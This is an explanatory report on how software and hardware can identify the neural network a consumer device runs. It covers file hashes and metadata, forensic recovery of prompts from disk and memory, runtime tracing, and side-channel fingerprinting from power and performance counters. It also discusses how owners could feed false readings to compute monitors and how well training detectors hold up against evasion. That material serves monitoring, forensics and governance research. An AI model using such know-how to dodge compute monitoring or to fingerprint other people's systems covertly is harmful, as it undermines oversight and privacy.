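# Can software or hardware reliably detect which neural network a consumer device is running?

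## What does it mean to identify the neural network on a device?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from learned numbers rather than rules that a programmer wrote. Networks that write text and code once needed a data centre. Smaller ones now run entirely on a phone, a laptop or a home graphics card, and many are free to download. Whether anybody besides the owner can tell which network a device is running depends first on what "which network" means. The phrase has several meanings, and they can give different answers for the same file.

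### What a model file contains

A trained neural network, or model, consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture specifies the number, type and width of the layers. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and two models with the same architecture but different weights can behave quite differently. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run.

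Qwen3.5-9B is one of these. It has 8,953,803,264 weights in 32 layers, according to the inventory published with *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (Qiu, Xu et al., 2026). Its vocabulary has 248,320 tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up about 18 gigabytes, slightly more than fits on an RTX 5080, a high-end gaming card. So people who run it at home tend to download a quantized copy, which stores the weights in fewer bits. In the usual method, described in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), the software divides the weights into short blocks, typically of 32 numbers, rounds each number to a small integer, and keeps a scale for each block to convert the integers back.

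The copy used as an example from here on comes from lmstudio-community, an account on the model repository Hugging Face. Its quantization is labeled Q4_K_M, meaning roughly four bits per weight. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) gives the copy's size as 5,627,044,256 bytes, or about five bits per weight. The extra bits come from the block scales and from a minority of the weights that stay at higher precision.

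The file is in a format called GGUF, which *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) describes as one of the most widely adopted for running models locally. According to the format's specification, Debian's *gguf.md*, the file starts with a short marker and a version number. These are followed by a list of labelled facts about the model, including the tokenizer (the table that turns text into tokens), and an index of every block of weights with its name, dimensions and number format. The weights themselves come last and account for nearly all the bytes. The architecture label is required, but the model's name, its author and the model it descends from are optional.

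The model runs only after a runtime such as llama.cpp loads its file. When someone types a question into an application such as LM Studio or Ollama, the application passes the text to the runtime. The runtime puts the text into the layout the model expects, splits it into tokens and runs them through the 32 layers, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

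An ordinary model reads all its weights from memory for each new token. On a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip, Qiu and colleagues ran a slightly larger Q4_K_M copy of the same model, 5.68 gigabytes, at 66.6 tokens per second. Multiplying the two figures gives about 379 gigabytes of weights read per second, almost exactly the memory speed of 380 gigabytes per second that they measured, though the match is not usually this close. Speed is therefore a clue to a model's size, but not a dependable one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. Its file is about four times as large, yet it ran faster on the same laptop, at 81 tokens per second.

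### Five questions

An observer who wants to identify the network on a device could be asking any of these, in rough order of difficulty:

1. Is the device running a neural network at all?
2. Is it training a network, or running a finished one (inference)?
3. Which architecture does the network have?
4. Exactly which weights does it use?
5. Which earlier model did it come from?

A good answer to one of them helps surprisingly little with the next.

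Researchers have made the most progress on telling training from inference. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed it as an open question whether anyone could reliably sort computing work into training, inference and non-AI. By April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cited classifiers that detected training in data-centre records with 95% accuracy, but warned that nobody had systematically tested them against people trying to hide it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) then tested for such evasion on nine Nvidia graphics processors, including three consumer models (a laptop RTX 4050, an RTX 5080 and an RTX 5090). Its classifier used nine readings taken once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory in use, and separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. This works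 because computing the corrections to the weights takes about twice the arithmetic of running the network forward, so training uses roughly three times the energy of inference on the same number of tokens.

The "everything else" category includes chat models, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, so a result of "not training" doesn't show whether a neural network is running. The inference runs included language models from the small TinyLlama to a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, and all these models fall into the same category.

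Every GGUF file must carry an architecture label, but the same label can cover models of different sizes. The example file's label, "qwen35", appears on both Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B in Qiu and colleagues' inventory. The two smaller models also share a vocabulary and have 32 layers each, but their layers differ in width, at 2,560 and 4,096. A model's name doesn't determine its architecture either. In the same inventory, the most heavily compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, while the other copies, from the same uploader, have 65.

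Knowing every dimension of a network usually can't show whether it is the original or a fine-tuned version, meaning one that somebody trained further, because the two normally have the same dimensions. File names are also poor evidence. One vendor's catalogue lists *Qwen3.5 9B Finetuned*, whose file name differs from that of a standard Qwen3.5-9B copy by one character, a full stop instead of a hyphen. Even copies of the unmodified model can differ. Two Q4_K_M copies, uploaded by lmstudio-community and Unsloth, differ in size by 53,478,208 bytes. Whether they have "the same weights" depends on whether the observer means the same file or the same learned numbers before rounding.

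A cryptographic hash can establish whether two files are the same. It is a short fingerprint that software computes from every byte of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. The Tin Nguyen Lab keeps a copy of Unsloth's file on Hugging Face, and its page, *Qwen3.5 9B GGUF*, lists the hash so that anyone can confirm the match. The lab notes that a match proves its copy is identical to Unsloth's, but not that Unsloth converted the Qwen team's weights faithfully.

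A hash can't show which model another was derived from. Changing one weight produces a completely different hash, so an unfamiliar hash might belong to a close relative of Qwen3.5-9B or to an unrelated model. GGUF files have fields for a model's parents, but filling them in is optional. A fine-tuned model tends to keep its parent's architecture, but a distilled model, which learns by imitating another model's outputs, need not. Knowing the parent is also of limited use in predicting behaviour. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it can survive.

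### Known models and unknown ones

Accuracy figures for identification usually measure how well a detector distinguishes among a fixed set of known models. A detector built from recordings of fifty models might be right nearly every time when a device runs one of them. If the device runs a fifty-first model, the detector will still return one of the fifty names unless its designers added a "none of these" option, which requires them to decide how unfamiliar a signal must be to count as unknown. Across millions of devices, even a low error rate would produce many misidentifications.

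The list would also be long. Unsloth alone publishes 25 quantizations of Qwen3.5-9B, and other uploaders and people who fine-tune the model add their own. A table of hashes is the extreme case. It identifies the files it lists almost perfectly but misses every other file, including one newly re-quantized for innocent reasons.

Rahman and Tajdari's experiments suggest how much familiarity matters, although they concern training rather than model identity. In their hardest round, the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier. The updated classifier caught every disguise included in its training data, and between 43% and 87% of those left out. Unfamiliar hardware was less of a problem when the training data were varied. A classifier trained on eight of the nine processors scored above 99% on the ninth, whichever one they left out, but a classifier trained on a single consumer card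 often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

### The observer and the owner

How much an observer can learn depends on its level of access to the device. An ordinary program running under the owner's account has more access than people tend to assume. Ibrahim and colleagues ran such a program on Linux machines with consumer AI software and recovered users' prompts from memory after the model had finished answering. The operating system and the graphics driver have deeper access, because they handle every file the runtime opens and every piece of memory it requests. The chip maker works at a lower level still, designing the firmware and the counters inside the processor, but it needs a way to get the readings back from machines it has already sold.

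Someone nearby with a sensor needs no access to the software, but can measure only the signals that leak from the case or through the power cable. A remote party normally sees only what the device sends, and has to ask for attestation, a signed statement from the chip about the software it has loaded. Some owners, however, leave their model servers open to the internet. On 4 July 2026 Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone could reach, and 854 of them exposed complete model metadata.

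The owner's attitude matters at least as much. A cooperative owner will hand over the file, so identification is mostly clerical. An indifferent owner doesn't help, but leaves file names and metadata unchanged. Identification is much harder when the owner resists, because on a personal computer the owner usually controls the software that any monitoring program relies on.

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a customer who rents a cloud machine from an operator who owns it. The customer controls their own programs but not the operating system or the hardware, while the operator controls all the software and could feed a monitor false readings. Their results hold against the operator only if the chip protects its readings from tampering, which would require hardware that has not yet been built. The owner of a gaming PC is in the operator's position, so the 98.2% result applies there only if the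 owner does not falsify the readings or the chip prevents it. *Beyond Training* reaches a similar conclusion about the monitoring of finished models by commercial providers. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rates are ready with existing commercial technology, but only if the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Ansari also treats the company that serves a model, the person who uses it and the person who fine-tunes it as separate possible adversaries, but on a home computer all three can be the same person.

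### Who wants to know, and who has left home machines out

An employer may want to know whether staff are running an unapproved model on a company laptop, and generally has administrative control of the laptop. An app maker may want to confirm that the model its software installed is still in place. The Tin Nguyen Lab keeps its own copy of the Qwen file for a related reason, so that a feature that installs a local model keeps working from a source its maintainers control. Investigators with a seized machine have the disk and plenty of time, and are more likely to ask about the exact weights or which model they were derived from.

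Regulators have thought about monitoring AI computation more than any of these, but mostly in data centres. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend leaving out consumer-scale computing altogether. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, want companies that rent out computing power to keep records and verify what customers do. They think these companies could use data they mostly already hold to work out whether a job is training or inference and how much computing it used, but not finer details such as the training data. When a person runs a model at home, no such company is involved. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that many of the rules rely on the authorities knowing where the large clusters of chips are.

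A home machine falls far below the thresholds in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which covers groups of chips with more than the speed or memory of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. Reaching that would take about 80 RTX 5080s by memory, or roughly 130 by the speed that Qiu and colleagues measured.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) supports exempting gaming cards even though it describes Nvidia's best ones as "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than its data-centre cards. It argues that inspectors and intelligence agencies would quickly notice a state or a large company using consumer cards in bulk, that recalling the cards already sold would be impractical, and that the harm restrictions did to trade and access would outweigh their benefits. It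 accepts that malicious actors could still get small amounts of computing power.

Exempting home machines matters little if serious harm needs a lot of computing, but if a compressed model of a few gigabytes is enough, those machines are the ones to worry about. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves this open, asking what an "off switch" for AI would look like if consumer hardware could support dangerous work. *Beyond Training* says that rules about training no longer suffice partly because capability is moving onto consumer hardware, but it treats local use as a gap in its coverage without assessing how serious that gap is. Research has also given consumer hardware low priority. Rahman and Tajdari remark that governance proposals generally don't cover it, and they included their three consumer cards to see whether the classifier would work across different chips.

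## What can software with access to the device read directly?

The simplest way to find out which model a computer is running is to look through its files, its running programs and its memory. The owner can do this, and so can an employer with administrative control or an examiner who has seized the machine. It works very well when nobody has tried to hide anything.

### File names and metadata

The folder a file sits in can be more informative than its name. LM Studio puts each download in folders named after the publisher and the Hugging Face repository it came from. Murtuza (2026) notes in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* that the path therefore still shows where the model came from if the user renames the file. Ollama keeps a short list, called a manifest, for each downloaded model and files it under the model's name and version. llama.cpp has no standard folder for models, so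 users keep them wherever they like.

Software can also find model files without relying on their names. Every GGUF file begins with the same four bytes, the letters "GGUF", so a scanner can check the start of each file. Searching a raw copy of a disk, including deleted space, can produce false matches. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, so a terabyte of random data would contain that sequence about 230 times by chance. Checking that a valid version number and sensible metadata follow eliminates nearly all of these.

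The metadata gives the architecture, the quantization, the vocabulary and the amount of text the model can handle at once. A fine-tuned copy normally has the same values in all of these fields, and anyone can edit the descriptive ones without changing how the model behaves, so Murtuza's claim that an examiner can use them to "precisely fingerprint a model" is too strong. Metadata is better for ruling models out. For example, a file with 32 layers of width 4,096 is not a copy of Qwen3.8-27B, whatever the file is called.

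Finding a model file also doesn't prove that anyone chose to have it. LM Studio comes with a small model, nomic-embed-text-v1.5, for searching documents, so a scanner could find a GGUF file on the laptop of someone who had never downloaded a model. Recent versions of LM Studio also store model descriptions separately from the weights, and a description can stay on the disk after the user has deleted the model.

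### One exact copy, one changed byte

An investigator who has the hash of the Qwen3.5-9B copy described earlier can check whether a laptop contains that file. Software reads all 5,627,044,256 bytes of the candidate file and computes its SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit number. If the two hashes match, the files are identical for practical purposes. An unrelated file has about one chance in 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ of matching. If someone compared a million known models with a trillion files, the chance of any accidental match would still be only about one in 10⁵⁹. Deliberately creating a different file with the same hash would require breaking SHA-256.

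If the laptop's copy differs by one byte, such as a letter in the model's description, its hash won't match, even though the weights are unchanged and the model gives exactly the same answers. About half of the hash's 256 bits will differ from the original's, as they would for an unrelated file. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Because similar files don't have similar hashes, a list of hashes also misses quantized and fine-tuned copies.

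Hashing the parts of a model separately makes it a little easier to recognize a model that has been modified. Ollama stores the parts as separate files, each named after its own SHA-256 hash, and several models can share a file. If a user renames a model and changes its system prompt, the weights file doesn't change, so its hash still matches. Reading the hash from the file name is quick, but software has to recompute it to be sure the contents match.

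These methods suit people who want the check to succeed. Ibrahim and colleagues verified the hashes of their four model files before each round of experiments to make sure every test used identical bytes, and they give the hashes to anyone who wants to repeat the work. An app maker could check its own installed model in the same way. Client-side scanning, which checks everybody's files against a list of forbidden ones, uses the same calculation but intrudes much more on privacy.

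### Finding a runtime on a company computer

Employers often want to know whether anyone is running a local model, and with what program, before asking which model it is. Security software on company computers commonly records which programs start, which files appear and which network ports (numbered channels through which programs exchange data) open. Programs that run models locally leave traces in all three places.

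Ollama runs as a server and listens on port 11434 by default. On Linux, its installer also creates a user account and a background service, both named "ollama". Windows keeps records of programs that have run, which can show that somebody used Ollama or LM Studio even after the application's logs are gone. The command that starts llama.cpp normally includes the location of the model file. Ollama and LM Studio will also list their models for other programs on the machine, but the list contains whatever names the application has on record, so it proves little if someone has disguised a model.

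A scan from elsewhere on the network finds much less. Ibrahim and colleagues counted exposed servers by searching for the names of the two products on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. This finds only servers that accept outside connections. Ollama normally accepts connections only from its own machine, so a scan of the office network would miss an ordinary installation that software on the laptop would detect.

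A tool recognises only the runtimes it has rules for. llama.cpp is open source, so anyone can compile their own version, and many other applications contain it. Ollama can also run inside a container, a packaged environment with its own file system, which changes where its folders are stored. Murtuza investigated containers only in part. Murtuza also recommends rules in YARA, a common language for describing file patterns, to find model files outside the usual folders. But the experiments measured how much of a conversation an examiner could recover, not how many runtimes such rules would miss or how many files they would wrongly flag.

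### What examiners recover

Forensic examiners have more time, and they want to know what somebody did with a model as well as which one it was. Murtuza installed Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on virtual machines running Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux, copied the disks before and after, and ran the same ten prompts on each. The results varied by application:

| Application | Recovered from disk after a normal shutdown |
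|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten prompts and all replies, with times and the model's name |
| Ollama | All ten prompts typed at the command line, but no replies, and nothing sent by other programs |
| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the command that started it, and none typed in interactive mode |

The model's name is the useful part of the LM Studio record for identification, because it links a model to a particular conversation at a particular time. A hash shows that the file is present, but not whether anyone has used it.

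Ibrahim and colleagues tested later versions on an Ubuntu laptop and also found prompts in a plain-text LM Studio log, but none in Ollama's files. This doesn't necessarily contradict Murtuza, since the Ollama history file only records prompts typed into Ollama's command line. Such results are specific to the versions and settings tested. When they turned off one LM Studio logging option, prompts stopped appearing in the files they searched.

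Software can search memory when the disk holds no evidence, and on phones memory can be the only source. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues studied IRIS, an Android chat app that doesn't save conversations to storage. After they deleted a chat in the app, its contents were still in the app's memory. Their tool, ORISA, recovered every token within the model's current context window (the stretch of text it can still use) across 60 configurations of ten Android apps, and about a third of the older tokens that the model had already dropped.

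To interpret those tokens, ORISA has to find the model file that produced them. While a model is running, the runtime keeps a description of it in memory. ORISA compares the architecture, quantization, number of layers, width, number of attention heads and trained context length in that description with those of every model file in the app's storage, and picks the file that matches on all six. This works well for choosing among the few models on one phone, but it usually can't distinguish a model from its fine-tuned version.

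The app must also still be running when the examiner gets the phone. Ibrahim and colleagues saw the same limit on their laptop, where prompts stayed in memory through later requests and a ten-second pause but disappeared from the regions they examined once they shut the server down.

A device's memory can contain a model's weights, which researchers have used to work out where the model came from. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) recovered 30 models from main and graphics memory and got all of them running again. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) also recovered the program code around the weights. Their tool, ZEN, compares the weights and code against a library of known base models. It identified the correct base model for all 21 models they tested, including Llama 3, even where developers had customised as much as 83.3% of the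 model.

In one example, the code helped the tool trace a drone's image-recognition model to a public model called YOLOv5. The similarity score was 0.98 for the code, compared with 0.82 for the layers and weights and 0.94 for all three combined.

The perfect score applies only if the base model is in the library and the system is written in Python with a common framework such as PyTorch. Both conditions matter for home computers. llama.cpp, which runs most of the applications discussed here, is written in C and C++. The examiner also needs a complete, untampered copy of memory from a machine without hardware memory encryption.

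### Watching the model run

An observer can also monitor the runtime as it works instead of reading the files. *ProfInfer* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for llama.cpp. The tool is meant to help developers find out why a model runs slowly, but its output also reveals a lot about the model.

ProfInfer attaches probes to particular functions in llama.cpp using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. Whenever llama.cpp starts or finishes an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, a probe records the time, the type of operation, and the names and dimensions of the blocks of numbers involved. Each record also includes which earlier results the operation used, so ProfInfer can join the records into a complete diagram of the network.

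Zou and colleagues drew these diagrams for three small models, and they are easy to tell apart. Unlike LLaMA3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B has an addition after each of three matrix multiplications in every layer. Gemma2-2B has six more operations than LLaMA3.2-1B in the attention part of a layer. The layers also have different dimensions, 2,048 in LLaMA3.2-1B and 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

This is strong evidence of architecture, and it doesn't depend on the file's name. But a fine-tuned copy would normally produce the same diagram. The tool can also record which experts a mixture-of-experts model selects for each token (four out of 60 in the model Zou and colleagues tested). That choice depends on the learned weights, so it might help separate models with identical architectures, but they used it to explain delays in reading from storage. They knew which models they were running, so there is no accuracy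 figure for identification.

Tracing slowed text generation only slightly in tests on Orange Pi and Rubik Pi boards, which are single-board computers with phone-class processors. Full tracing slowed it by between 1.7% and 4%, depending on the version of the tool and how much it recorded. Recording only the start and end of each token and of each larger block of work slowed it by 0.1%. For comparison, llama.cpp's built-in option for writing out a diagram of the model made a single pass through the model 13% slower.

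Access is the harder requirement. Linux normally reserves this kind of probing for administrators, so an ordinary app could not probe other apps. An employer could do it on a managed laptop. Owners could do it on their own devices, but they could also switch it off.

The tool also has to be built for a specific runtime. Zou and colleagues read the llama.cpp source code to find the functions to trace, and their probes look for those functions by name. Supporting a different runtime would mean repeating this work, which might not be possible if the source code is closed. Even within llama.cpp, the detailed tracing covers only ordinary processors, graphics chips programmed through the OpenCL standard, and one type of Rockchip AI accelerator. Zou and colleagues leave support for other hardware to future work, including support for CUDA, the Nvidia software that most gaming PCs with Nvidia cards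 use to run these models.

### When the platform supplies the model

Identification is trivial when the platform supplies the model. Apple and Google build language models into recent phones, and apps that use them send requests to the operating system instead of loading their own weights. The company that made the system chose, distributed and updates the model, so it already knows which model it is. This applies only to the built-in model. An app like IRIS lets users download open-weight models from Hugging Face and run them inside the app, in which case the phone's maker supplies only the chip and the operating system.

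Web Models API's *Models belong in every browser* proposes extending the same arrangement to open-weight models in web browsers. A web page would ask for a model by its ID, the user would approve or refuse, and the browser would run that model or report that it couldn't. It could not quietly substitute another. Each ID would stand for fixed weights, a fixed tokenizer and default settings, and a changed release would get a new ID. Sites could share one stored copy of the weights, but users would grant and withdraw permission separately for each site and model.

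If browser makers adopted this, a browser could keep an exact record of which site used which model. No one has yet decided who would run the shared catalogue of IDs or which tests would check that different browsers behave alike. The page would also have to trust the browser, because someone running a modified browser could return answers from any model they liked, and the ID itself would not reveal the swap.

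### When having the file is the offence

For most people the exact identity of a model file has no legal consequences. The clearest exception is in UK law on AI tools for making child sexual abuse images. Sections 72 to 74 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which together cover the whole United Kingdom, make it an offence to possess, make, adapt or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A generator can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which seems wide enough to include a file of weights.

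The offence did not take effect when the Act became law. The official text labels all three sections "prospective", and the Act's commencement section lets the Secretary of State decide when most provisions take effect.

 The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* likewise describes the offence in the future tense.

The Act's test is whether someone made or adapted the thing to create such images or to make them easier to create, and it contains no list of banned models. A hash match could quickly settle this for a known generator that people share unchanged. For an unfamiliar file, prosecutors would have to show what its maker intended it for. They couldn't determine that from its dimensions or architecture label, because a general-purpose image model and a version adapted for abuse can have the same layers.

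The defences also depend on evidence beyond the file itself. A person can argue that they didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, what the file was, or that someone sent it unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Download folders, timestamps and saved prompts would then matter as much as the weights. Investigators have a separate defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, so they can hold a generator to examine it. However, most forensic work on home applications covers programs that generate text. An examiner looking for an image generator would face different software and often different file formats.

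Possession is not usually the offence, even within this Act. The government's overview page, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, describes a separate offence covering "nudification tools", which produce fake nude images of real people. The page lists making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply them, but not possessing them. Going by that summary, finding such a tool on someone's laptop would not be enough to show an offence, even if the software were identified with certainty.

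## Can a model be recognised from how it uses the processor?

Renaming a file or switching to an unfamiliar runtime can defeat methods that read files and trace programs. But the processor still has to do the model's arithmetic, and it measures its own activity while doing so. Researchers have used those measurements to recognise a model's architecture, check its size and distinguish training from other work. The four main studies all used Nvidia chips, so they provide little evidence about phones, Macs or AMD graphics cards.

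### What a processor reports about itself

Telemetry is the set of readings a chip gives about its general condition. On Nvidia cards, any program can get these readings through a software library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of them, covering how busy the processor and its memory are, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the rest of the computer. Every Nvidia graphics processor since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides all nine, and collecting them once a second doesn't measurably slow the machine.

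A performance counter is a hardware register that counts events, such as bytes read from memory or multiplications carried out. Programmers use a tool called a profiler to collect these counts and find out why their code is slow. Profilers often collect them separately for each GPU kernel, a small program that runs on the graphics processor. Counters are much more detailed than telemetry, but they take longer to collect and often require more permission.

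A program needs little access to read a processor's telemetry, such as its power draw. In an experiment for *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a program running under a separate, unprivileged account read the power draw of an A100, a data-centre chip, every 20 milliseconds while another account's model was running. In a second test, a program given only a small slice of the chip could still read the whole chip's power draw.

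The readings are coarse, however. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that its NVML power reading is an average over one second, which is too long to isolate short stretches of text generation. At 20 tokens per second, the copy of Qwen3.5-9B used as an example in earlier sections goes through its 32 layers 20 times in that second, so the average covers 640 layer runs. Taking readings more often doesn't separate them.

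### Why a model leaves a pattern

Qwen3.5-9B is a dense model, which means the processor reads all its weights for every token. At 20 tokens per second, the processor reads about 113 gigabytes per second from the 5.63-gigabyte example copy. Someone who knows both rates can divide the reading rate by the token rate to get the model's size, 5.6 gigabytes.

The reading rate alone doesn't identify the model. A 2.8-gigabyte model running at 40 tokens per second would produce the same 113 gigabytes per second, and so would an 11.3-gigabyte model running at 10. The amount of memory in use helps to narrow this down, since a card using 7 gigabytes can't be holding an 11.3-gigabyte model. But that figure also includes the model's stored data about the conversation and anything else on the card, such as a game or the desktop, so it only sets an upper limit on the model's size.

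The calculation underestimates a model's size in two common situations. A server answering several people at once can read the weights once and produce a token for each of them. A mixture-of-experts model leaves many of its weights unread.

Counters for individual kernels can show much more. Most of a language model's work is multiplying by large matrices of weights, and the number of bytes a kernel reads depends on the dimensions of its matrix. Qwen3.5-9B's layers are 4,096 numbers wide, and a square matrix of that width holds about 16.8 million weights, or 10.5 megabytes at five bits each. Qwen3.5-4B's layers are 2,560 numbers wide, which gives 6.6 million weights, or 4.1 megabytes. The same group of operations repeats for every layer, so counting the repetitions gives the number of layers.

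### Size and shape, but not the learned numbers

None of these quantities depends on the values of the weights. Reading a weight of 0.25 takes as many bytes as reading a weight of −0.5. If one company fine-tunes Qwen3.5-9B to draft contracts, another fine-tunes it to write poetry, and both quantize their versions the same way, the two models will run the same kernels in the same order on matrices of the same size. An observer could distinguish either model from Qwen3.5-4B, but would have very little evidence for telling the two apart.

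*WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of this. Its method predicted a card's average power draw and the time between tokens using only published facts about the card and the model, such as the number of weights, layers and attention heads, and not the values of the weights. One input was the time needed to read all the weights once, which is the model's size divided by the speed of the card's memory. The median error in predicting power was 2.0% for models the method had not seen, running on fully loaded cards.

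The data covered 42 dense models with up to 27 billion weights, on eight server cards. It excluded mixture-of-experts models and the two consumer cards in the original dataset, the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090.

The same results suggest that power draw isn't a very good way to identify a model. On fully loaded cards, the predictions scored 0.96 out of 1 for ranking the cards by power, but only 0.44 for ranking the models. This is probably because a fully loaded card draws close to its power limit whichever model it is running.

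*Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services* (Malan, Peluso and colleagues, 2023) lists ten earlier attacks on hidden models. The six remote attacks, which used signals such as timing, performance counters and resource use, recovered at most the architecture. Two attacks recovered weights, and both needed physical access to the hardware.

One partial exception is the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, mentioned earlier. Another is that fine-tuning can make a model's answers longer or shorter, which changes how long the processor stays busy. But the length of an answer also depends on the question, which an observer who sees only telemetry doesn't know.

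### Recognising an architecture

Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022), in *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, tried to recognise networks from memory use and the load on the main and graphics processors. They used the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, intended for uses such as on-device object detection. Their measuring program ran a utility supplied with the board and needed no administrator rights. It took readings about every 1.6 milliseconds while another program loaded an image-recognition network and used it to label a picture.

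The researchers made 400 recordings of each of eight families of networks, such as ResNet and MobileNet. They trained a classifier on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Given seven or eight seconds of a recording, the classifier named the right family 99% of the time. With less than three seconds, it did much worse.

Naming a model's family is easier than naming the model, because ResNet18 and ResNet152 count as the same answer even though one has far more layers. Because the classifier only had to name the family, it could also classify some networks it had never seen. When Patwari and colleagues tested it on new members of five of the families, it named the right family 87.2% of the time.

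Memory use was the most informative reading. The main processor and graphics processor of a Jetson share the same memory, so a single figure covers both the weights and the data passing through the network. Patwari and colleagues rescaled every recording from 0 to 1, so the classifier learned the shape of the memory curve, not how much memory the network used. They got similar results on two larger Jetson boards, the TX2 and the Xavier NX: 98.9% for networks in the training data and 86.6% for new ones.

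These figures depend on the board running one network and nothing else. When Patwari and colleagues ran an encryption program at the same time, accuracy was 86.4% with the program processing 10 megabytes of data and 16.9% with it processing 100 megabytes. Random guessing among eight families would be right 12.5% of the time. It is fair to assume that nothing else is running on a camera that does one job all day, but not on a laptop with a browser open.

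Clock speed can also be a clue, but a limited one. Malan and colleagues monitored the clock of the main processor in a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Jetson TX2. When they sent a network one request after another, the clock rose to its maximum and stayed there, whichever network was running. They could tell the networks apart only when they left gaps between requests, because a lighter network then left the processor idle for longer and the clock slowed down.

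With this method, a classifier identified which of 12 image networks was running with 98.7% accuracy on the Raspberry Pi and 92.4% on the Jetson. It could distinguish members of the same family, such as MobileNet-V2 and MobileNet-V3. But Malan and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each board and each power-saving policy that controls the clock. They also controlled the requests, which someone secretly monitoring another person's laptop would not. The largest of the 12 networks was 14 megabytes, about 1/400 the size of the Qwen file.

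### Counting kernels

A profiler gives much better evidence. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026), first released as EZClone, used an Nvidia profiler in a mode that adds up activity over a whole run. The profile lists how many times each type of kernel ran and its total, average, shortest and longest running times, but not the order in which the kernels ran. It also includes memory transfers and a few telemetry readings.

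This is enough because Nvidia's software libraries choose a kernel according to each layer's type and size. For example, GoogLeNet and InceptionV3 are both image networks from the Inception family. On a Tesla T4 card, GoogLeNet spent about 32% of its graphics-processor time in a kernel that performs convolutions (the sliding-filter operation typical of image networks) using a shortcut called the Winograd method. InceptionV3 spent about 39% in a kernel that uses Fourier transforms.

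The number of kernel calls can reveal how many layers a network has. Over ten runs of the language model RoBERTa, one matrix-multiplication kernel ran 240 times and another ran 720 times. That is 24 and 72 calls per run, or one and three calls for each of the 24 layers in the large version of RoBERTa.

Anwar and colleagues collected 3,600 profiles of 90 networks in 21 families on a Tesla T4 data-centre card and a Quadro RTX 8000 workstation card. The 90 include 24 networks that they counted twice because versions exist in both PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common frameworks for building neural networks. When the training and test profiles came from the same setup, InferNet identified the exact network 100% of the time, and it did nearly as well using only the three most informative kernel measurements.

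Accuracy fell to 75% when the profiles came from different cards, even though both cards belong to Nvidia's Turing generation. The fingerprint includes running times, which vary with the speed of the card. Training on profiles from a mix of cards and frameworks substantially improved the results.

A 100% score for telling apart 90 networks doesn't mean the method would work as well on someone's home computer. Only ten of the 90 networks were language models, mostly older ones such as BERT, and none of them ran in llama.cpp. InferNet also needs access to a profiler. Nvidia added an option that restricts profiling to administrators, and Anwar and colleagues say their method applies only where the observer can still use the profiler. An employer with administrative control of a laptop would normally have that access, but an ordinary app might not.

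### Checking a claimed size

An observer can check whether a particular claim about a model is true instead of trying to identify the model. For example, a customer who pays for a large model may want to know that the provider hasn't substituted a cheaper, smaller one. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computer architecture conference ASPLOS in March 2026, describes a system for checking this.

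Wave collects performance counters while a model runs and relates them to the sizes of its matrices, using the relationship between bytes and dimensions described above. Its code, sept-usc's *Wave* on GitHub, includes data from an H100 data-centre processor and two consumer cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5080. To test a provider's claim that a model has at least a certain size, the software searches for a smaller model that would also fit the observed counts. If it finds one, the claim fails. It can check a claimed maximum size in a similar way.

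The tests for the minimum size used various configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models. Each run generated two tokens, and the check used only the second. To see whether Wave could detect a discrepancy of about a quarter, the tests used claims of 0.75 and 1.25 times each model's real size. For example, if a model had 8 billion weights, Wave should accept a claim of at least 6 billion and reject a claim of at least 10 billion. Such a check would normally pass a fine-tuned model along with the original.

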